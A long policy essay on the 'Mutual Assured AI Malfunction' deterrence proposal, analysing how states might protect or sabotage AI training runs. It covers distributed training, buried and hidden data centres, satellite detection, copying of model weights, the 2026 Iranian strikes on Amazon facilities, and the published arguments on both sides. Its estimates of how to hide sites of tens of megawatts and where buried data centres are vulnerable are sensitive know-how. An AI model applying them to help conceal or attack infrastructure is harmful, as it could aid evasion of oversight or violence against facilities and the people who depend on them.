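The efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant-72B's participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. The 94.5% is the share of time they spent computing, and it leaves out any extra training needed because they synchronised less often. The figure for Pluralis-8B compares the whole system with a conventional cluster, so it is a better guide to how much efficiency is lost by dispersing computing. Pluralis-8B was also a harder test because most of its participants used consumer graphics chips.

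Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text in a normal data centre, scored 65.6%. That is a good result for Covenant-72B, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since found better data and methods. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

These runs withstood the loss of participants well, as they would need to in an attack. Machines joined the Pluralis-8B run 669 times and left 607 times without stopping it. In smaller tests, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines helped combine the updates, and it recovered once the system had removed the failed machines.

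All three runs were small. Twenty Covenant participants with the minimum of eight chips each had 160 chips in total, whereas the largest data centres hold the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing used for the biggest models of 2025. It found that the computing used in such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, four times as fast as in frontier training, but did not expect them to catch up this decade.

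Recent growth looks slower than that. Covenant-72B used about eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, and their technical reports came out some 15 months apart, which implies growth of roughly fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate internet training would only keep pace with the frontier.

### A few campuses or thousands of small sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company linking a few of its own data centres and a crowd of contributors training a model over the internet, both of which are often called "distributed". Linking data centres keeps nearly all the performance but still leaves a government worried about an attack with large targets. Training over the internet leaves hardly any targets, but it has not come close to frontier scale.

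Linked campuses are the more realistic option for a leading project. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres and judges that it would work, but expects developers to expand single sites to several gigawatts first. At the time, xAI planned to expand its Colossus data centre in Memphis from 350 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts, and OpenAI planned to expand its site at Abilene, Texas, from 240 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. Microsoft and Google have since begun building linked campuses of about a gigawatt each because they are short of power, not because they fear attack.

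Spreading out a training run protects it less than spreading out enrichment plants, because one surviving plant may be enough to make a bomb, while a surviving campus also has to do the work of those destroyed. Suppose a run would take 100 days on 12 equal campuses, and an attacker destroys four on day 50. The other eight need 75 days to do the remaining 50 days' work, so the run finishes 25 days late. If only one campus survives, it needs 600 days to do that work. If the attacker hits all 12 and has a 90% chance of destroying each, it has only a 28% chance of destroying every one, but on average only about one will survive.

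But that enforcer would have to attack 12 places instead of one, possibly in 12 different regions of a large country. It may need more aircraft or missiles than it has, and the attack would look much more like the start of a war. So dispersal to a few campuses probably raises the military and political burden of a strike more than it reduces the strike's chance of working.

Thousands of small sites would be hopeless to bomb, but even the training runs conducted over the internet depended on a few central services. Covenant's participants exchanged all their updates through Cloudflare's online storage, and a single program admitted new machines to the Pluralis run. An attacker could target these services instead of the chips, much as Raas and Long advised Israel in 2006 to concentrate on the few essential sites. A state that expected this could set up backups, which is easier than building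 a second data centre.

A country with many data centres also has a reserve of computing without dispersing anything. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. The largest site held less than 2% of that stock. Companies use most of those chips for other work, but a government could take them over. How useful they would be depends on how large a site is needed to train the model in question.

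### Shrinking needs

Many leading models used less computing in training than most people outside the companies thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He was responding to similar data from OpenAI. An Anthropic employee later clarified that the number includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores.

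Epoch AI estimates that one of Microsoft's newest sites can perform about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than four days. A site with 4% of that capacity could complete the same run in 100 days. Many data centres could therefore take over such a run, and an enforcer that destroyed the largest data centre might achieve very little.

Kaplan's figure covers most but not all models, and a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest may well have used more. The figure also presumably leaves out the experiments that taught Anthropic how to train so efficiently. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a project confined to a small site might repeat known methods but struggle to discover new ones.

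*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, if training a model takes 1,000 megawatts today, reaching the same capability with the same chips and training time would take about 167 megawatts a year from now and 28 megawatts in two years. Better chips would reduce the power further.

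If a state forbids a rival to build a model with a specific dangerous capability, the state's threat will weaken at about this rate even if the rival takes no protective measures. A target that needs 28 megawatts is easier to hide, bury or duplicate than one that needs 1,000. Most of the efficiency gain comes from ordinary research, some of it published and some possibly done by the enforcer's own scientists. It would happen without any red line, so it is not really a countermeasure.

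This calculation doesn't apply to a frontier that keeps moving. Developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build better models rather than smaller data centres. When Epoch AI made its estimate, the computing used for frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that is equivalent to 30 times as much computing each year at constant efficiency, or 900 times as much over two years. After two years, a hidden project using 28 megawatts would have a model as good as today's, but its rivals would have made two more years of progress.

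Progress at the frontier may be speeding up. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–25. Progress on other measures of capability did not accelerate as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why.

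As computing needs shrink, a red line drawn at a fixed capability becomes harder to enforce every year, but a line against being the first to reach the next capability does not weaken in the same way, because the leader still needs a great deal of computing to get there.

Reinforcement learning also makes dispersal easier. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same prediction error after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of the work attempting problems, which separate machines can do with little contact, even using a version of the model that is a few updates old. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run with more than 800 machines, those attempting problems used four times as much computing as those updating the model, so about 80% of the work was easy to spread.

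### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran attacked commercial data centres in the first days of the 2026 war, though nobody is publicly known to have bombed one to stop an AI training run. Amazon confirmed on about 2 March that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that another drone had damaged a third facility, in Bahrain, by landing nearby (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

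The drones damaged the buildings and cut the power, and in some places the water used to put out fires caused further damage. Six months later, on 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the UAE, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Amazon said it was replacing equipment and would give an update "in the coming months".

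In terms of the earlier formula, these raids were cheap and caused a long delay, since a few drones put large, expensive buildings out of use for more than half a year. The delay may overstate how long repairs take, though, because fighting resumed in July and Amazon had little reason to install new equipment where Iran might hit it again. Replacement chips are also hard to get when so many companies want them.

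Although the strikes damaged Amazon's buildings, most of its customers were running again in other regions after they restored backups or copied data that they could still reach. The customers who permanently lost data had stored it only in the damaged zone. Cloud companies build several separate facilities in each region so that one can take over from another, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that this failed when Iran hit more than one at once. An AI project could reduce this risk by keeping its backups on another continent.

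The attacks also led the UAE to reconsider the 5-gigawatt AI campus it is building with American companies. It had planned a single site of about ten square miles near Abu Dhabi. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was changing the plan because of the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) describes a network of smaller, hardened sites. Warner's *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (2026) reports that the UAE is also considering putting some of the project underground, and PostToday (2026), a Thai news site, mentions defences against drones and missiles.

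These are plans, and six months after the attacks there were no reports of finished protection at the UAE site. The case therefore shows only how quickly a government can decide to harden and disperse. The value of hardening also depends on the attacker, since walls, netting and air defences that stop Iranian drones would do little against American bombers with GBU-57s.

The case also shows that a state that threatens other people's data centres risks retaliation against its own companies' large, exposed data centres. Iran was the target of the war, and it hit buildings that belonged to a company from the country attacking it.

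### Building above ground and below it

A new data centre above ground takes between a few months and a few years to build. The fastest well-known case is xAI's Colossus. The company says it installed the first 100,000 chips in 122 days in 2024, but it used an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power. American developers planning gigawatt campuses in 2025 generally expected construction to take between one and four years. A state that lost such a site but still had access to chips could therefore replace it in less time than Iran took to dig its tunnels.

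The well-known underground data centres are much smaller than the largest training sites. Green Mountain, in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger in Norway, has a capacity of roughly 25 megawatts and uses cold water from a fjord. Lefdal Mine, further up the coast, occupies an old olivine mine and has room for 200 megawatts or more. In China, Tencent opened a data centre in 2018 partly in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou province. All three use the rock as ordinary protection or for cooling, and the two Norwegian ones are mostly in space that had already been dug.

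Finding room for the chips is not the main difficulty. Nvidia's densest racks of 2025 held 72 chips and used about 120 kilowatts each. A hundred megawatts would power about 830 racks, which would take up about 2,500 square metres if each needed 3 square metres including the aisles. They would fit in a little over 400 metres of a tunnel 6 metres wide, like the entrances at Pickaxe Mountain. The transformers, pumps and pipes would need more space, but not a prohibitive amount.

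The heat is a bigger problem, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. To remove 100 megawatts with air that warms by 20 degrees, fans would have to move more than 4,000 cubic metres a second. At a brisk 10 metres a second, that would take openings with a total area of about 400 square metres, or eight to nine tunnels the size of those at Pickaxe Mountain. Water that warms by 10 degrees would remove the same heat at 2.4 cubic metres a second, which fits through a pipe about a metre across.

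A data center inside a mountain still needs cooling towers, a river, a lake or the sea to carry away the heat from its warm water, and an attacker can hit the towers or pumps without penetrating the rock. The power lines and transformers are equally exposed. Generators inside the mountain would need an air intake and an exhaust, which would give bombs a way in, as the ventilation shafts did at Fordow.

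Iran could seal the tunnels at Isfahan with earth in about two weeks because stored uranium needs neither power nor cooling. An operating data centre needs both, so it can't be sealed this way. But a government could switch off its chips and store them in sealed tunnels during a crisis, losing computing time instead of the chips.

An attack on the power or cooling of a buried data centre would likewise interrupt the work more than destroy it. Training programs save their progress regularly because chips often fail. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A site that lost power could resume from the last saved point once the power came back. Repairing a power line might take days, but buyers of large transformers have recently waited two years or more, so a sensible builder would keep spares underground.

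Chip supply limits every form of rebuilding. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs about $30 billion. Amazon alone planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, enough for about seven such sites. A rich country could afford to rebuild after an attack, but if it depends on foreign chips, its suppliers might stop selling to it.

Efficiency gains make burial easier. If a forbidden model needs 1,000 megawatts today, no existing underground site could train it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same model would need 28 megawatts in two years, about the capacity of Green Mountain. A state that began digging a gigawatt cavern now, and took as long as Iran did, would finish when the model needed only about 130 kilowatts, roughly the power used by a single rack. It would be foolish to rely on the trend lasting that long, but a state that wants only a fixed capability probably has little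 reason to dig on such a scale. A state that wants to stay at the frontier does have a reason, but it would have to wait years for the cavern.

### What gives a data centre away

Commercial satellite images can show a large data centre from the start of construction. They show the foundations, power lines, substation and rows of cooling equipment, and analysts count the cooling units to estimate how much power the site uses. Planning permits and contracts with electricity companies provide more detail in countries that publish them.

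Heat is difficult to hide. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, had a thermal camera flown over xAI's site in Memphis and found 33 gas turbines running, though the city's mayor had said only 15 were in use. A state would be less willing to allow such a flight over a secret site, but military satellites also carry thermal sensors.

A building full of AI chips looks the same from above whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. American analysts had the same problem with the disguised reactor at al-Kibar. Satellites are also poor at finding sites that share a building with something else. Epoch AI lists an aluminium smelter in Bahrain that uses 1.6 gigawatts. A 28-megawatt data centre next to it would add less than 2% to the power demand, which a change in production could easily explain.

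Concealment therefore gets easier as computing needs shrink. On the LessWrong thread, backslashN worried that Kaplan's disclosure was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring the largest clusters, because less closely watched clusters may now be enough. The worry seems justified for models that use fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but much less justified for a gigawatt campus.

Satellites cannot spot the small machines used in a training run over the internet. A server with eight chips uses around 14 kilowatts and fits in any office building. But the participants have to find each other and exchange data constantly, and the Covenant-72B run used a public blockchain to coordinate them. A secret project would need private connections, people who keep quiet, and thousands of chips from sellers who do not ask questions. Purchase records, informers and intercepted messages are probably a greater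 threat to its secrecy than satellites.

Governments could also make their data centres more visible or easier to attack without hitting anything else. Data Center Dynamics reports that the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals would deter each other by threatening sabotage, recommends remote sites to limit harm to bystanders.

### Copying the weights

A finished model is the easiest thing to protect. The 671-billion-parameter model in Epoch AI's example takes up 671 gigabytes if each weight uses one byte. Copying it would take about 25 hours over the 60-megabit home connection, an hour and a half at one gigabit a second, and nine minutes at ten gigabits a second, a normal speed for a data centre. Somebody could also carry it away on a few hard drives.

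A single server with eight modern chips can run a model of that size, though not for many users at once. Once the model has been copied, an attack on the original data centre would reduce how much the owner could use it but would not take it away. The enforcer therefore has to act before training ends, much as Israel had to strike Osirak before Iraq started the reactor. A training run that takes four days at the largest site leaves very little time to notice it and decide whether to act.

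Training over several sites can automatically create copies of the model. Every participant in the Covenant-72B run held the entire model and updated it about every 21 minutes, so an attacker would have had to destroy every copy to erase it. Avraham and colleagues designed the Pluralis system so that each machine held only one part of the model and nobody could take the whole. But if all the machines holding any one part were lost, the run would have to go back to a saved copy.

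A state that fears theft more than bombing may accept the risk of keeping few copies of its model. Each extra copy gives a rival another chance to steal the weights, and a rival that already has them has less need to attack.

### Times and costs

The table gives rough estimates of how long each step would take a well-funded state that already has AI chips. Confidence is high where someone has done and timed the step, and low where the estimate is based on other kinds of construction.

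| Countermeasure | Likely time | Cost in performance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying finished weights to other sites | Minutes to about a day | None, but more risk of theft | High |
| Moving an interrupted run to another existing data centre | Days to weeks | Slower if the second site is smaller | Medium |
| Linking several large campuses | Months if the campuses and fibre exist, one to four years if not | Small with fast fibre; up to 1.6 times the computing for a dozen sites that synchronise rarely | Medium |
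| Training over many small internet sites | Weeks to months for small models; frontier scale unlikely before 2030 | About a third of output lost in the Pluralis run; perhaps six times the computing at 10,000 sites | Medium for small models, low for large ones |
| Waiting for efficiency gains | About one year for a sixfold reduction, two for 36-fold | Falls behind a moving frontier | Medium |
| Adding walls, netting and air defences | Months | Little | Low |
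| Fitting out an existing mine or tunnel | One to three years | Limited by power and cooling, so far to about 200 megawatts | Low |
| Digging a new site for a large data centre | About five years or more | Little once finished, but the work is visible throughout | Low |
| Hiding a site of tens of megawatts | One to two years, or less in an existing factory | Too small for the largest models | Low |
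| Hiding a gigawatt campus | Probably not possible for long | – | Medium |

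## Arguments over threats to sabotage AI projects

The owner of a finished AI model can copy it in hours, so a state that wanted to stop a rival's project by force would have to act before training ended. In March 2025 the Americans Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states will do this, and that the threat of it could help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

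No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's leading AI project to stop it from advancing, so the debate rests on reasoning and a few war games. Reasoning can identify what must be true for such a threat to work, and war games can show what worries people who play officials in a crisis, although the players face no real retaliation. Neither can establish how likely a real government would be to attack, or whether the attack would succeed.

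### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that no rival could resist, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so the paper predicts that those states would disable the AI project before either could happen, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

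The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. But under MAIM, a state threatens a preventive attack, before its rival has the capability, like the attacks Israel carried out against reactors in Iraq and Syria.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. They fear that a state that began one could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

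They think AI projects are easy to disrupt because the hardware costs billions of dollars, fills very large buildings and gives off a lot of heat. Most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. They add that such data centres cannot easily be built underground, and that protecting a project against all these threats would take time and effort that its developers need to stay competitive. Developers who did build underground would still face hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

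"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and continues with covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI, are at the top. The paper says physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several ways to keep these threats usable. States should tell each other what would provoke each step of escalation, and they should avoid fortifying their AI projects. They should put large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers. The inspectors could be AI systems that report whether a site is following the rules without revealing how its models work.

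In the nuclear cases, the enforcer tried to overcome the target's countermeasures, whereas the MAIM proposal calls for the target to forgo them. A state would agree only if it valued being able to stop its rival more than protecting its own project, and the leading state has the least reason to agree.

### What would cross the line

Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone could tell when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. If the United States approaches superintelligence through many small improvements, China will have no obvious moment to act.

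Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a recognisable activity, and that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold. If talks fail to make a limit clear, a state can use low-level sabotage to signal that a project has crossed it.

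The cyberattack is not a very close analogy. A foreign government gains little by testing how much damage to the power grid the United States will tolerate, whereas an AI company gains something each time it automates a little more of its research. The change from AI that assists researchers to AI that works alone may also be gradual. An ambiguous line also makes it easier for the enforcer not to act. President Obama's warning about "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving around left him free to take no action when Syria moved some.

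There may also be too little time to respond. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that plans to stop AI progress by force assume that outsiders can recognise dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most forecasts are for months or years, and that better monitoring would allow states to set earlier limits. An earlier limit leaves more time, but a government would have to attack a nuclear power on less evidence of danger.

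### What a rival could see

Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of how close a project is to superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that took much less money and infrastructure to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A state that watched only buildings could miss a better algorithm. It could also mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for dominance when the owner was actually preparing a national cloud service.

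Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose a state watches 20 foreign AI projects, one of which has crossed its red line. Its analysts recognise a real crossing 90% of the time but wrongly suspect 10% of the other 19 projects. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so only about a third of alarms will be correct.

Arnold also expects development to spread over many laboratories and sites, which would strain the resources of intelligence agencies. China may find spying easier, because American companies have been careless about security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. The spying could itself cause a crisis, since an agent monitoring a rival's progress can also steal the methods behind it.

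Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that their proposal creates the danger, but it does not help an enforcer decide whether to attack. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations strengthens Arnold's point, because enforcers now have to watch more than the few largest sites.

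### How much time an attack could buy

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would stop a project for long, since its owner could rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, and an attacker destroys 90% of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country is back to its original stock in seven months. After a year it has 70% of the chips it had planned, which puts it about four months behind.

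The government could also give the leading project a larger share of the surviving chips. If the country lost 90% of its chips, a project that had been using 20% of the original stock could be given nine-tenths of the remainder. It would then have 9% of the original stock, a loss of a little over half its computing power.

The delay is longer if the attacker also stops new chips from arriving. But if training becomes six times as efficient each year, the remaining 10% of the chips could train the original model after about 15 months. This might take longer, because researchers need chips to discover more efficient methods.

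Few states could destroy 90% of a large country's AI chips. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls that he and two RAND colleagues thought neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack on the biggest campuses is more feasible, but it would leave the target with more to rebuild from. If each attack delayed a project by four months, an enforcer would need three a year to keep it at a standstill, and the target would have a strong reason to protect its sites better after the first.

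Even a short delay may be useful. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. An attack that delayed the leader by six months would bring the two level, as long as the leader did not retaliate against the attacker's own data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues worry mainly about one state getting far ahead, so that might be enough for a time. It would be much less useful to someone who wanted several years to learn how to control superintelligence.

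The threat might also fail to deter even if the attack would work. The RAND critics observe that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project an enemy destroys, so it may as well try. This resembles the earlier example, where a target builds a weapon unless its chance of being stopped is above three in four. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threatened state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose a less dangerous way to develop AI. They also think a state that hardened its project despite warnings would reveal its hostile intentions, and so justify stronger action. That could strengthen the enforcer's resolve, but it would not make the hardened project easier to destroy.

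### Differences from nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM has more in common with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than with MAD. Iran is a better comparison because both involve preventive attacks, but protecting a data centre is different from protecting an enrichment plant.

Burial is less useful for an AI project than for a uranium stockpile. Iran could seal its stored uranium behind earth, but a working data centre's power and cooling systems stay exposed. Burial becomes more useful as training requires fewer resources, at least for a state that wants only a particular capability.

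Dispersal also protects an AI project less than it protects a nuclear programme, because each surviving campus has only its own share of the computing power. But AI chips are much more interchangeable than nuclear facilities. A government can take over commercial data centres, whereas Iran could not quickly convert an ordinary factory to enrich uranium.

It is harder to verify what an AI project has done than what a nuclear program has done. Before the 2025 war, inspectors could weigh and seal Iran's uranium, even if they had lost track of some centrifuges. An AI project has no comparable material to measure. Inspectors could count its chips, but chips that serve customers can be switched within hours to training a forbidden model.

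Rebuilding an AI project takes less specialised manufacturing knowledge than rebuilding Iran's centrifuge programme, because the owner can buy the equipment. But the owner depends on a few chip suppliers, while Iran had learned to make its own centrifuges. Saved copies of an unfinished model also make recovery easier, because work can resume where it stopped, whereas Iran had to replace destroyed centrifuges.

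The greatest difference is that the main rivals already have nuclear weapons. Clinton in 1994 and Trump in 2025 considered attacking countries with few or no nuclear warheads. An American attack on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese attack on American ones, would risk nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and think Chinese leaders might prefer American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. This danger does not count as erosion by the test used for North Korea's artillery, because it existed before anyone proposed a red line on AI. A threat of physical attack would therefore be extremely dangerous to carry out from the first day.

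The lower steps of the escalation ladder, such as cyberattacks, look more credible. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, considers cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes, partly because states already carry them out against each other. But better computer security can block cyberattacks.

A state's own data centres are also vulnerable to retaliation, as Amazon's losses in the Gulf showed. This vulnerability favours a country with little AI industry to lose. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia has no other way to compete.

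Because model weights can be copied, a state could steal a rival's model instead of attacking the project, an option with no close nuclear equivalent. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A commenter on their article who defended MAIM counted such theft as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. But theft leaves the victim's project running, so it does nothing about the danger that somebody loses control of a superintelligent system, and it puts the system in more hands.

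Finally, unlike most nuclear programmes, commercial data centres supply thousands of businesses with everyday services. Attacking one could interrupt hospitals, banks and shops, including some in countries that had taken no side. Building data centres in remote places would reduce the number of people killed nearby but not the harm to distant customers. Commercial use also makes a developer's intentions harder to judge. Microsoft and Google link distant campuses to get enough electricity, but a suspicious government might think they were preparing to withstand an attack.

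### War games and estimates

The war games suggest that a government's willingness to attack depends heavily on what its leaders believe about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, within 12 months. Then an American company said it had reached AGI and asked the government for help.

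Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action and were more willing to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about losing control of AI preferred an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of the American lead. All of them had to judge technical claims they could not easily check. The exercise tested how participants reacted to a rival's programme, but not whether burying or dispersing it would have changed their reactions.

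Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a different game, usually played by four teams representing governments and other participants in an AI race. Teams playing governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful systems. That makes preventive attack a plausible choice, but a failed attack has no consequences for the players outside the game.

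A RAND analysis reached a similar conclusion. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the risk of a preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Convincing governments of AI's importance could therefore make attacks more likely. Delaney lists raising China's awareness of the risks among the policies a MAIM supporter might favour.

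Delaney also estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The result is sensitive to small changes in judgments that nobody can measure. Lowering each figure by ten points gives 15%, and raising each by ten points gives 39%.

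### Forbidding protection

If hardening data centres weakens the threat of sabotage, states could treat the hardening itself as a violation. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. But hardened data centres have many more innocent explanations than tunnels in Iran do. The United Arab Emirates, for example, began to reconsider its single AI campus because Iranian drones had hit data centres nearby.

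Cybersecurity is an even harder case because the measures that stop a foreign government from sabotaging a model also stop criminals and terrorists from stealing it. Hendrycks and his colleagues want to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands, but a supporter of MAIM who followed Delaney's list of policies would avoid the highest level of security so that rivals could still see into the project and disrupt it. A company can't easily give Chinese intelligence that access without exposing itself to other attackers.

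Better security could also make an eventual attack more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. An enforcer would no longer have any steps it could take without starting a war. This is a good reason to worry about hardening AI projects, but a company guarding against theft is unlikely to accept it.

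An agreement not to harden AI projects against sabotage might hold if each side could discover cheating soon enough. Suppose that each state gains 3 units a year while both stay exposed. A state that secretly hardens gains 4 a year until its rival finds out, after which both harden and gain only 1. If each state values next year's gain at 80% of this year's, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays secret for more than four years. Satellites would probably reveal a large tunnel well before that. A small site might stay secret longer, and one that produced a decisive advantage within four years would be worth building even if the rival was certain to find it later.

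Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. In his simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does. Repeating the game, adding powerful new weapons and allowing pre-emptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. An agreement on hardening may therefore depend on whether the two governments fear AI itself as well as each other.

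Mazarr recommends instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and defending their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors making the AI industry more resilient rather than restricting its progress. If neither side could disable the other's projects, neither would gain by striking first in a crisis.

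The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would bring power. Mazarr expects many small steps, with faster progress in some fields than in others, which would give a rival time to respond to each. In that case, protecting AI projects lowers the risk of war and has few drawbacks. If Hendrycks and his colleagues are right about a sudden leap, the same protection would shelter the project that threatened everyone else. A promise not to attack would then be hard to keep, because the side falling behind would have to trust the winner indefinitely.

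### Limits on location and inspection

States could instead agree on where large AI data centres may be located. Remote, declared campuses would suit developers better than a ban on security, since many already want huge sites with their own power supply. The commenter who defended MAIM suggested that states might keep their computing power centralised, even when technology no longer required it, to preserve their mutual vulnerability.

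Such an agreement would need frequent revision. If it covered only data centres above a certain size, efficiency gains would soon let smaller ones train the same models, and the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered many ordinary commercial sites. A fixed threshold would encourage developers to build just below it, causing the dispersal it was supposed to prevent. The agreement would work better as a limit on frontier projects, which will probably need large campuses for longer.

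Inspection could make smaller sites easier to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted visits to data centres, which might eventually replace some spying and sabotage. They argue that governments will have little reason to accept inspectors unless they are threatened with something worse. Iran's history partly supports this, since it halted and later negotiated over parts of its nuclear programme under pressure.

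But an attacker could use a list of declared sites to choose targets, so a state that expected an attack would want to keep its most important site off the list. Carrying out the threat could also end the inspections. After Iran's plants were bombed, the IAEA lost access to them and could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. An inspected state would need some assurance that compliance would protect it, which brings back the commitment problem. Arnold adds that AI inspectors may not be ready before the systems they are meant to detect.

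### Threats to the supply of chips

Chip supply is a more concentrated target than data centres because a few factories make most advanced chips. If a country's stock triples every year, two-thirds of the chips it will have in a year do not exist yet. Cutting off new chips for that year would leave it with a third of the stock it had planned, without any attack on its data centres.

Not every enforcer could safely threaten to cut off a rival's supply of AI chips. A government that controls the suppliers can refuse to sell, as the United States has done with China. A government without that control would have to blockade or attack factories, many of them in Taiwan, and could start the war it hoped to avoid. It might also lose its own supply. China, for example, still wants foreign chips, so trying to cut American companies off from Taiwanese ones could slow Chinese projects too.

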